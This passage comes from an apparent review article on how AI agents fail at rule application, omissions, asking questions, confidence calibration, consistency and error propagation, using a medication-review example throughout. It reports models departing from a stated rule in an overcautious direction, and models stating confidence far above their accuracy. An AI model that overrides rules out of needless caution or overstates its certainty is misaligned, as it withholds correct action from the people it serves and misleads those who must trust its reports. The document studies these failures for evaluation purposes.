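Wang calculated the actual chance of winning by simulation and compared the decisions with what the rule required. Of 1,928 decisions, 731 were wrong, and 653 of those included enough detail to trace the error:

- **Bad inputs** accounted for 37.8%. Haiku's estimate of its chance of winning was off by more than 15 percentage points.
- **Misapplied rules** accounted for 33.4%. The inputs were plausible, but the decision did not follow from them.
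- **Borderline cases** accounted for 28.8%. The numbers were close to a threshold.

In one misapplied case, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. The rule it had just restated required a raise, but it called, citing a marginal hand. Of the 218 misapplications, 99.5% were too cautious in this way. Arithmetic is probably not the problem, because a model that could not compare two numbers would also be too aggressive in some cases.

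The mix of errors depends on the model. Misapplied rules made up only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors, while bad inputs made up 51.5%. A developer who measured only one model could easily pick the wrong remedy for another.

When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of its hand, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. The same instruction would be risky in a clinic. In the NHS study, 49 failures came from applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient, and a model told to apply guidelines mechanically would presumably make more of these errors. The poker rule has no exceptions, but someone has to notice when a prescribing guideline doesn't fit the patient. An agent therefore has to follow some rules strictly and depart from others, and the poker experiment tests only whether it can follow a rule strictly.

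### Whether missing knowledge explains rule errors

Normand and colleagues argue that rule errors do not come only from missing knowledge, which would mean that giving the agent the right documents cannot fix them all. In their study, contextual errors outnumbered factual ones by 153 to 25, or about six to one. That ratio depends on how they classified the errors. They count the 30 misunderstandings of UK practice as contextual, even though they attribute them to a gap in the model's basic knowledge. Counting those 30 as factual lowers the ratio to 123 to 55, or a little over two to one, which makes missing knowledge a substantial cause but not the main one.

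A more direct test is to supply the rules and see how many errors remain. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 240 tasks in six domains, including tax and procurement. In one setting, agents had to find the relevant rules in the original documents and apply them to facts scattered across files. In another, they received rules that experts had already checked. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 55.29 out of 100 when it had to find the rules and 60.43 when it received them. Across the seven models compared in detail, supplying the rules added 3.79 to 8.15 points.

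The small gain is surprising given how GPT-6.1-Sol failed when it had to find the rules itself. In 54.9% of its failed runs, the first decisive error was choosing the wrong rules even though the relevant evidence was available. If that had been the only error in those runs, supplying the right rules should have raised the score by far more than five points. Many of those runs would probably have failed later anyway. Some of the remaining errors may also come from collecting the facts, which the agents had to do in both settings.

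Agents score much lower on tasks with more rules. When agents had to find the rules, the average score across 11 models fell from 76.5 on tasks with three rules or fewer to 23.6 on tasks with 14 or more. The medication-review agent would have a fairly easy task if it checked one drug against one dose limit, and a much harder one if it reviewed a patient with ten drugs and four diagnoses.

Supplying knowledge helps models much more on simpler questions. *KLEAR* (2026) tests eight models on Korean questions that require the same knowledge but different amounts of application. With the knowledge supplied, seven of the eight models scored between 83.3% and 100% at the middle level. At the hardest level, scores across the models ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised the hardest-level scores by another 2.9 to 15.3 points, which suggests that many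 of the remaining errors came from misapplying the knowledge.

An agent may also fail to recognize that it needs a rule it has access to. For example, if a contract gives "business day" an unusual definition on page 2, a model that reads only page 40 will assume the ordinary meaning. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) points out that a model may be able to apply a definition without recognizing when to look for one. Page 40 may contain no hint that a special definition exists, in which case better reasoning about that page would not help.

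Flexible standards may lead to more errors than firm rules. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compares how GPT-4o and human judges decide which state's law should govern a case, and finds that legal errors, especially GPT-4o's, are concentrated where the law sets a flexible standard. The judges made few errors under a firm rule, but two of them used a public-policy exception to avoid a state's cap on damages. Because people also depart from rules they know, a fair assessment of an agent needs a human comparison. Neither the NHS study nor *LexAgentHallu* includes one.

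Song and colleagues found that models which broke an airline's rules in the middle of a long task could apply the same rules correctly when they saw them in isolation. They attribute this to the other material that had built up in the model's input, such as search results and earlier messages. A clinic could use the same check to diagnose a faulty recommendation, by giving the model only the guideline and the relevant facts. If the error disappears, the model could apply the rule and something else in the task interfered. If the error persists, the fault is more likely in how the model reads or applies the guideline.

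## Omissions and failures to ask or refer

An agent can apply every rule correctly and still fail by not mentioning something the patient needs. It makes an error of omission when it fails to recommend something the doctor should do, and an error of commission when it recommends something the doctor should not do. In the medication review, advising a higher dose of gabapentin is an error of commission, and not warning about ibuprofen is an error of omission.

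Errors are classed as commission or omission by what the agent advises, not by the effect of the advice. An agent that wrongly writes "continue ibuprofen" makes an error of commission, while one that never mentions ibuprofen makes an error of omission, although the patient takes the same tablets either way. An agent that wrongly recommends refusing a rent supplement also makes an error of commission, even though the tenant goes without money she is owed.

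Omissions are harder to notice than incorrect statements because nothing in the text looks wrong. A doctor can look up a suspicious dose, but has nothing to look up when a warning is missing. Finding the omission requires an independent list of what the review should contain, and making that list takes most of the work of redoing the review.

Researchers can miss omissions for the same reason. Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, report 19 hallucinations and only one omission in 11 AI-drafted summaries at a hospital in Kyoto. Two raters compared each statement in the drafts with the patient's record, which catches unsupported statements but can miss omissions because there is no statement to check. The low count may also be partly real, because the software listed possible diagnoses for the therapist to choose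 from and so tended to include too much.

### Four kinds of omission

| Kind | In the medication review | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out an action | The agent knows about the ibuprofen but gives no warning | A list of needed actions |
| Stopping the inquiry too early | It finds the gabapentin problem and never checks the other drugs | A record of the agent's steps |
| Not asking for missing information | The record doesn't list drugs she buys herself, and the agent doesn't suggest asking her | Knowledge of what the agent did not know |
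| Not referring | It adjusts her doses but doesn't suggest that a kidney specialist see her | Criteria for referral |

One case can involve several of these failures. An agent that never asks about non-prescription drugs will also leave out the ibuprofen warning, and a reviewer who sees only the final advice can't tell why the warning is missing. The remedy depends on the cause, since a checklist of actions would not help an agent that acts without first gathering the facts, as the model in the NHS medication study often did.

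### Severe harm in specialist consultations

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, listed the needed actions in advance. They started with questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and changed details to protect the patients. The test has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Each case has ten variants, with changes that should not affect the advice, which brings the total to 1,100.

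Eight language models proposed good and bad actions a doctor might take in each case. Merging duplicates left 4,249 options, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or referring the patient. Three physicians rated every option on a nine-point scale.

| Rating | Meaning | Error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | The doctor should do it | Omission, if the model leaves it out | 7 mild, 8 moderate, 9 severe |
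| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | None | None |
| 1 to 3 | The doctor should not do it | Commission, if the model recommends it | 3 mild, 2 moderate, 1 severe |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe. In the overall score, mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, so the weights do not mean that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one.

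In the July 2026 version of the study, models gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The figures have changed between versions (the highest rate was 22.6% in an earlier one), so citations should name the version.

For comparison, the researchers scored a plan of doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Because that plan omits everything, a severe omission was apparently possible only in those cases. This makes the worst model's result of 24.6% look less reassuring. If omissions accounted for four-fifths of that figure, the model made a severe omission in about half the cases where one was possible.

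One case concerned a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted severely to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. Her doctor asked whether she could continue taking it. GPT-5.5 recommended canceling the next dose, consulting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next dose more slowly, with protective drugs and frequent checks of her vital signs. The decision to give the dose is an error of commission, which a doctor reading the plan could question. Although the plan is detailed, nothing in it indicates that an allergist should see her first.

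The automated grader probably overcounts omissions. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it often marks an action as missing when a model implies it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor.

The list of options may hide other omissions. If none of the eight models proposed a needed action, the list may not include that action, and then no model would lose points for leaving it out.

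The rates also don't predict how many patients would be harmed, because the researchers selected clinically significant cases and a doctor might supply what the model left out. The researchers also added missing details to the cases, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model would ask for them.

### Physicians who left out the AI's advice

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study with 101 physicians, who each wrote plans for six of the cases. For two cases they could use only conventional resources such as internet searches, for two they could chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. They wrote better plans when they had access to AI.

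Physicians often left out appropriate advice from GPT-5.4. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or GPT-5.4 did, so the physicians and the model had omitted different things. Physicians who used the chat averaged only 1.8 messages per case, and some used the AI little or not at all.

An omission in the final plan is therefore weak evidence that the agent failed. A hospital that audits only what doctors sign would blame the agent when a doctor dropped its advice. But the study doesn't establish that patients would have gone without the missing care. The same strict grader scored the physicians' plans, and a doctor may leave out a routine follow-up visit because it seems too obvious to write down.

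### Why a study of clinical notes reached a different ranking

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be clinically significant. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, using 18 combinations of prompt and workflow. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

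| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 16.7% |

A hallucination was more than twice as likely to be major as an omission. But there were nine times as many omissions, so they made up 286 of the 370 major errors (77%), close to the share in NOHARM. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies arises because one measures how dangerous a typical error is and the other measures which errors account for most of the danger.

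How much an error matters also depends on the task. A note has to leave out most of a conversation, so a reviewer will find many small omissions that change nothing, but leaving an item out of a treatment plan can mean that a patient misses a test or a drug. A hallucination in a note also differs from an error of commission in a plan, because it may record a symptom the patient never had without recommending anything. In Asgari and colleagues' study, however, major hallucinations were most common in the plan section of the note.

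The number of omissions also depends heavily on the prompt. In one series of experiments, Asgari and colleagues cut major omissions from 61 to none across 25 notes by revising it. Because GPT-4 is an old model, the rates themselves matter less than how the two kinds of error compare.

Omissions were somewhat more common than hallucinations in a study of emergency stroke treatment, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*. Single models had an average omission rate of 38.5% and a hallucination rate of 33.6%. With several models working together, the rates were 24.5% and 20.6%. These rates don't measure how much harm each kind of error would do.

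### Stopping the inquiry too early

In a viva voce, an oral exam for medical students, the examiner describes a patient briefly and reveals more only when the student asks. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) gave this kind of exam to six models, using cases from published reports. Each model could ask about the patient's history and request physical examinations before giving a provisional diagnosis, then order tests before giving a final one.

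The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35% of cases when it had to gather the information and in 69% when it received everything at once. The gap suggests that it often had enough medical knowledge to reach the diagnosis but had not collected the evidence. The models' training data may also have included the published reports, which could explain part of the gap if it made cases easier to recognize from their full descriptions.

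Chiu and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures by reason:

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate hypotheses | 348 |
| Premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too soon | 291 |
| Inadequate investigations | 90 |
| Errors in diagnostic codes | 9 |

Premature closure accounts for 39% of these failures. The figure is rough because premature closure is hard to tell apart from a wrong hypothesis, since a model that settles on the wrong disease and stops looking fits both categories. The paper also prints an "X" where the number of cases reviewed should be, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the counts.

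The models missed many relevant findings because they did not ask for them, yet they also ordered unnecessary and obscure investigations such as genetic tests. An agent that orders many tests has therefore not necessarily been thorough.

### Knowing when to ask

In the viva exam, the model is told to ask questions, but in ordinary work an agent first has to notice that something is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* by introducing 1,131 gaps, about four per task, into 300 programming and database tasks that models could usually complete. Of these, 42% were missing information, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. One task was to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of races, with no definition of "quick".

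The agents could question a simulated colleague, a language model that gave the missing information only if a question addressed one of the gaps. The table shows the results for the database tasks. An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
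| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model passed more than 9.4% of them when it had to ask for missing information. The two GPT models rarely asked and made assumptions instead. Gemini asked about more of the missing information in the database tasks, but nearly two-thirds of its questions there were irrelevant.

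Pass rates fell especially steeply because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could almost never pass without asking, and because missing a single gap was enough to fail. The share of gaps that an agent asked about better reflects its judgment. The models date from early 2026 and the tasks are not medical, so the rates may be quite different for a current agent reviewing medicines.

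Asking every question at the start would not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Similarly, a medication-review agent may not know that it needs the patient's weight until it looks up a drug whose dose depends on weight. Training can help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking good questions, it asked better ones and completed more tasks, and the gains carried over between programming and database work.

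### The cost of recommending everything

Any measure of omissions also needs to penalize unnecessary recommendations and questions. An agent that recommends every test, warning and referral omits nothing, but it is useless because the doctor still has to work out which of them the patient needs. An agent that asks the doctor about every uncertainty is no more useful.

Both NOHARM and HiL-Bench use a score called F1, which combines two measures. For questions, recall is the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that address a gap:

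F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and resolves four of the gaps. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its F1 score is 14.5%. In NOHARM, recall falls when a model leaves out needed actions, and precision falls when it recommends actions that the physicians rated inappropriate.

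NOHARM probably gives too little weight to unnecessary care, because its physicians rated only medical harm to the patient. An expensive and pointless test could therefore end up in the "uncertain" group, which counts for little in the score. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those that physicians recommended. Some of the extra spending may have been worthwhile, since physicians also leave out care that patients need.

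F1 weights precision and recall equally, which won't suit every decision. For the woman with melanoma, an unnecessary visit to an allergist would take some time and money, while a missed one could expose her to a second severe reaction. An agent should therefore suggest that referral even when it is unsure. It should have stronger grounds before suggesting a scan for an ordinary headache, where the likely benefit is small and a chance finding can lead to further tests. If a clinic sets one threshold for all recommendations, the agent will make too many trivial ones or too few important ones.

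## Miscalibrated confidence and inconsistent answers

A clinic that sets different confidence thresholds for referrals and scans has to trust the confidence the agent states for each recommendation. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of every 100 recommendations it makes at 80% confidence should be correct.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose the medication-review agent makes 100 recommendations and a pharmacist later checks them all.

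| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the recommendations:

ECE = (60/100) × 0.15 + (40/100) × 0 = 0.09

Expected calibration error is the average gap between an agent's stated confidence and its accuracy, so a perfectly calibrated agent scores zero. Agents state many different levels of confidence, so researchers first sort the answers into bins by confidence, and the score depends partly on where they set the bin boundaries.

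The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The agent in the example scores 0.194. If it had stated 80% confidence instead of 95% on the 60 recommendations, its ECE would drop to zero but its Brier score only to 0.180, because the 48 right recommendations would still have the same stated confidence as the 12 wrong ones.

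A calibrated model may still be unable to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence in every answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is close to zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the agent in the example scores 0.57.

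A model can also rank its chances of success fairly well while greatly overestimating them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open mathematical conjectures. Its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it succeeded 10.3% of the time. Its confidence tended to be higher when it succeeded (AUROC 0.714). Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, while an estimate of 10% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09.

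Models seem to become more overconfident as tasks get harder, and open conjectures are an extreme case. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A hospital that measures calibration on routine cases could therefore badly underestimate overconfidence on difficult ones. It also can't simply choose the most accurate model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares 15 leading models on 200 questions, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated, although two models had better Brier scores than the human tester.

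Calibration also depends on how the confidence figure is obtained. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence that four models stated in words had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27. Confidence calculated from the models' internal probabilities and then corrected had an ECE of 0.03 to 0.11.

### When overconfidence changes the decision

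Suppose a right recommendation brings a benefit B, a wrong one does harm H, and ignoring the recommendation changes nothing. If p is the probability that the recommendation is right, following it has an expected value of:

p × B − (1 − p) × H

The expected net benefit of acting is positive only when the probability p exceeds H / (B + H), where B is the benefit and H is the harm. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the doctor should act only when p exceeds 0.9.

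A recommendation at 95% confidence passes that test. Counting the benefit of a correct recommendation as 1 and the harm of a wrong one as 9, the doctor expects to gain 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. If such recommendations are right only 80% of the time, the result is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0, an expected loss. A doctor who followed all 60 of the 95% recommendations would then expect a total gain of 30 but get a loss of 60. The ECE of 0.09 makes the problem look small because it averages in 40 recommendations that the doctor would not have followed.

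Gaps of this kind occur in real models. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 13 "decision models", which choose from a list of options and return a probability for each one instead of writing text. The test was 1,273 US medical exam questions. Two of the models were about equally confident in their surest answers but not equally accurate:

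| | Jev | Solar Decide |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least 90% confidence | 877 | 1,017 |
| Average confidence in those answers | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 98.3% | 89.2% |
| Value per answer if harm is nine times benefit | 0.83 | −0.08 |

If Solar Decide's stated confidence were accurate, it would gain 0.79 per answer. Its accuracy could be as high as 91%, given the uncertainty in the estimate, but even then it might only break even.

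Across the 13 models, between 1.7% and 12.8% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A hospital that replaces one model with another therefore needs to retest its confidence threshold. Kev 4B, the least accurate model overall, got only 3.0% of these answers wrong, but it reached 90% confidence on just 199 questions.

### Confident errors in radiology and law

A doctor deciding whether to trust a confident recommendation needs to know what share of confident recommendations are wrong. Some studies report a different figure. For example, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) gives the share of all cases in which a chatbot was wrong and rated its confidence at 9 out of 10 or higher. This share was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. A chatbot can lower it by making fewer errors, even if its confidence ratings still don't help identify which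 answers are wrong.

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of serious errors that carried high confidence. The researchers generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 radiology reports from a Boston hospital. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question twice, once with the patient's age, gender, race and insurance and once without, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. An AI grader scored the 12,000 answers, and its scores matched a specialist panel's on 90.5% of a sample of 1,200.

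The models rated their confidence at 8 or higher for 88.4% of the clinically significant errors. (The counts for the three models add up to 146 such errors, although the abstract gives 131.) That percentage means little by itself, because the models gave nearly all their answers a score that high. But high confidence barely separated good answers from bad ones. About 16.1% of GPT-4o mini's answers were flawed, both overall and among its confident answers. The correlation between confidence and quality was no higher than 0.124 for any model.

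Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a partial exception. The published rates imply that it gave a score of 8 or higher to about 97% of its answers, but to only 16 of its 26 serious errors. A low score was therefore a useful but rare warning. All three models are now old, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

### Four problems called overconfidence

| Problem | In the medication review | How to test for it |
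|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated numbers | The agent says "95% sure" when it is right 80% of the time | Compare stated confidence with results over many cases |
| Assertive wording | It writes "this dose is safe" when the evidence is weak | Compare the wording with the evidence and the results |
| Acting without needed information | It sets a dose without finding out her weight | Check which facts it had when it decided |
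| Failing to abstain | It picks one of three drugs when none of them suits her | Give it cases in which every option is wrong |

In most of the failures that the NHS medication study called overconfidence, the agent acted without information it needed. Correcting its confidence percentages would not supply that information. Softer wording would not help either, and it can mislead readers if the agent hedges as often when it is right as when it is wrong.

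Few studies measure whether models hedge more when they are wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed wrong answers to questions that people find easy. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not label hedging in correct answers, so these figures can't establish whether hedging was a sign of error.

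### Failing to abstain

A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions may still fail to abstain when it should. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 was well calibrated, with 82.8% accuracy, 80.9% average confidence and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04. The researchers then replaced the right answer to each question with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19.2% of the time. GPT-4o, which was less well calibrated on the ordinary questions (ECE 0.119), chose it 38.2% of the time.

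The wording of that option probably lowered these rates. The questions still contained enough information to work out the answer, but the answer was no longer on the list, so a model that worked it out could reasonably treat "insufficient information" as false too. GPT-5's average confidence did fall to 69.1%, so its confidence partly reflected the change.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tested the original questions with added warnings that some clinical details might be missing. Confidence hardly changed, which they count as a failure to recognize uncertainty. But the warnings removed no information, and GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, so calibration did not require lower confidence.

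In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave ten models 5,314 passages from court opinions, each citing an earlier case, and asked which of five statements described what that case had decided. The models could also answer that none of the statements was right. This was the correct answer in 1,670 passages, where Demir had replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case. The six generative models, which write text in the usual way, still picked a statement in 38% to 86% of these passages. Jev, the most cautious of the four decision models, did so in 30%.

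Jev's caution had a price, since it also abstained on 26.2% of the passages where the right statement was available. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the generative models, did so on 4.2%. Jev also chose the wrong statement more often when the right one was there. Combining the published rates gives the totals:

| | Jev | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | About 960 | About 1,000 |
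| Unnecessary abstentions | About 950 | About 150 |

When a model abstains unnecessarily, a lawyer has to spend time looking something up, but a wrong citation can end up in a court filing. Even if a wrong citation were ten times as harmful as an unnecessary abstention, Gemini's answers would be slightly better overall. Both models' results could change, however, because a user could set a different threshold on Jev's probabilities and the generative models ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

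### Calibrated on average, wrong for one group

Suppose an agent makes one recommendation for each of 1,000 patients, 900 with healthy kidneys and 100 with kidney disease. If it states 90% confidence every time and 900 recommendations are right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

| Patients | Recommendations | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | 900 | 830 | 92% |
| Kidney disease | 100 | 70 | 70% |

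If a wrong recommendation does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, following the agent's advice for patients with kidney disease loses an average of 2.0 per patient. This loss doesn't show in the overall figure because the opposite error for patients with healthy kidneys cancels it out.

Testoni and Calixto compared ten open models and found that the reliability of confidence estimates also varied with clinical specialty and type of question (cited in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, 2026).

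Language also makes a large difference. Grimbly tested seven open models on translated versions of the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. The AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep its error rate at the English level, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions and would have to pass the rest to a person. Recalibrating the models separately for each language lowered the ECE but did not raise that share, because it left the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged.

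The models may rank answers poorly because of the language itself or because the questions are harder for them in that language. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions to match accuracy between the languages, the gap in ranking almost disappeared. The cause matters to developers looking for a remedy, but a patient who asks in Wolof gets less reliable confidence estimates either way.

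### Different advice on the same case

An agent is inconsistent if it gives different advice when someone submits the same case again. This can happen because language models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature.

A calibrated agent can still give inconsistent answers. An agent that states 80% confidence and proposes the right dose in eight runs out of ten is calibrated on that case, but it would recommend the wrong dose for two in ten identical patients. Someone who tested it once would probably see a correct answer and miss the problem.

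Inconsistency is also unfair when two people in the same position get different treatment. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a bank that risks a compliance failure because its disclosures change with the customer's phrasing.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test of contract questions, two models answered 24 and 25 of 30 items consistently, but on three and four of those items, respectively, they gave the same wrong answer every time.

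*Humanity's First Exam* measures accuracy and consistency together. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one question and three close variants. Many prompts involve images, such as one that asks for a count of the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt and estimated how often a model would answer every prompt in a family correctly four times in a row.

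| Model | Right on a single try | Right on four tries at one prompt | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure, which requires all 16 tries at a prompt to be right. If errors fell at random, a model that was right on 97% of tries would get all 16 right on only 61% of prompts. The best models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on every try, and half from prompts it sometimes got right. GPT-6.2 Astra's first two scores are nearly identical, so it was very consistent and most of its remaining errors were repeated.

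These rates are weak evidence of how often a medication-review agent would contradict itself. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and the models had no tools.

Tests closer to clinical work give mixed results. When Freyer and colleagues ran their 13 decision models three times, the share of questions with the same answer in every run ranged from 92.3% to 100%. The probabilities for those answers sometimes changed between runs. They point out that a clinic with a threshold of 0.90 would accept an answer at 0.91 but send the same answer for review at 0.89.

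*ALLMTS* (2026) covers 50 triage scenarios, each run ten times. A model that searched the web changed its answer between runs in 13 scenarios, while a system that followed a selected guideline step by step was right on all ten runs in 47 scenarios. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered ethical questions about healthcare ten times each. The median model gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of runs, depending on the question.

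An agent can place different orders from one run to the next even when its pass or fail grade stays the same. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models five times on each of 50 tasks in a simulated patient record system. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed orders in 43 tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 28 tasks the difference involved a coded value, a dose or the substance to be tested, and in 26 the model placed an order on some runs but not on others. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark failed all five runs.

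At a temperature close to zero, none of these clinical details changed, although some orders still went to different parts of the record system. The models are far weaker than current ones, so these rates don't indicate present performance. A low temperature may not be enough to make answers consistent on harder judgments. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) set the temperature to zero and asked leading models of the time who should win 500 disputes drawn from real cases. The models sometimes named opposite winners when asked exactly the same question again.

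Details that should not matter can also change the advice. In the radiology study, adding the patient's age, gender, race and insurance turned a good answer into a flawed one in 317 of 6,000 pairs. In one case, a model invented a rib fracture, citing the patient's age of 87, although the report described no relevant change. Overall, the added details raised the odds of a flawed answer by only 11%.

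People are inconsistent as well. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' and physicians' ratings of preventive measures for two patients. The physicians' ratings varied more in all four scenarios. For one patient with a short appointment, the median standard deviation was 1.39 for physicians and 0.55 for models. The physicians' spread presumably reflects disagreement between doctors, so it does not show how often one doctor would change their mind about the same patient. A clinic could measure that by giving its doctors a few disguised repeat cases, then compare the agent's consistency with theirs.

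## Errors that spread through tools, memory and multiple agents

An agent reviewing a patient's medicines makes a plan, calls tools, reads the results and stores them for later. It may also hand part of the work to another agent. Each of these steps can introduce an error that an agent later treats as fact.

| Activity | What goes wrong | In the medication review |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent leaves out a step or chooses the wrong one | It plans to check drug interactions but not kidney function |
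| Calling a tool | It uses the wrong tool or input | It fetches the record of another patient with the same name |
| Reading the result | It misreads correct output | The laboratory reports kidney function at 38% of normal, and the agent takes it as 83% |
| Remembering | It loses or ignores something it found earlier | It notes an allergy to codeine, then suggests codeine to replace the ibuprofen |
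| Handing over | It passes on a result without a detail the next agent needs | It tells a dosing agent "kidney function checked" and leaves out the value |

When an agent fetches the wrong record, the error is especially hard to catch because every later step can be correct. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a wrong ID or a missing filter can lead to results that are "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong". For example, if an agent based a dose on another patient's blood test, a doctor who compared the dose with the cited test would find that they matched.

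Forgetting seems to get worse as a task gets longer. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), small open models had to recognize codes they had already seen, and made more errors in longer runs. Listing the earlier codes before each step reduced but did not eliminate the errors. When the researchers repeated only the rules, errors still appeared in every run within 25 steps. Reminding an agent of the codeine allergy itself may therefore work better than reminding it to check for allergies.

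### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose each step is right with probability p, errors are independent and the agent never corrects one. The chance that all t steps are right is then p<sup>t</sup>. For 20 steps at 98% reliability, this is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67%, so about a third of reviews would contain an error.

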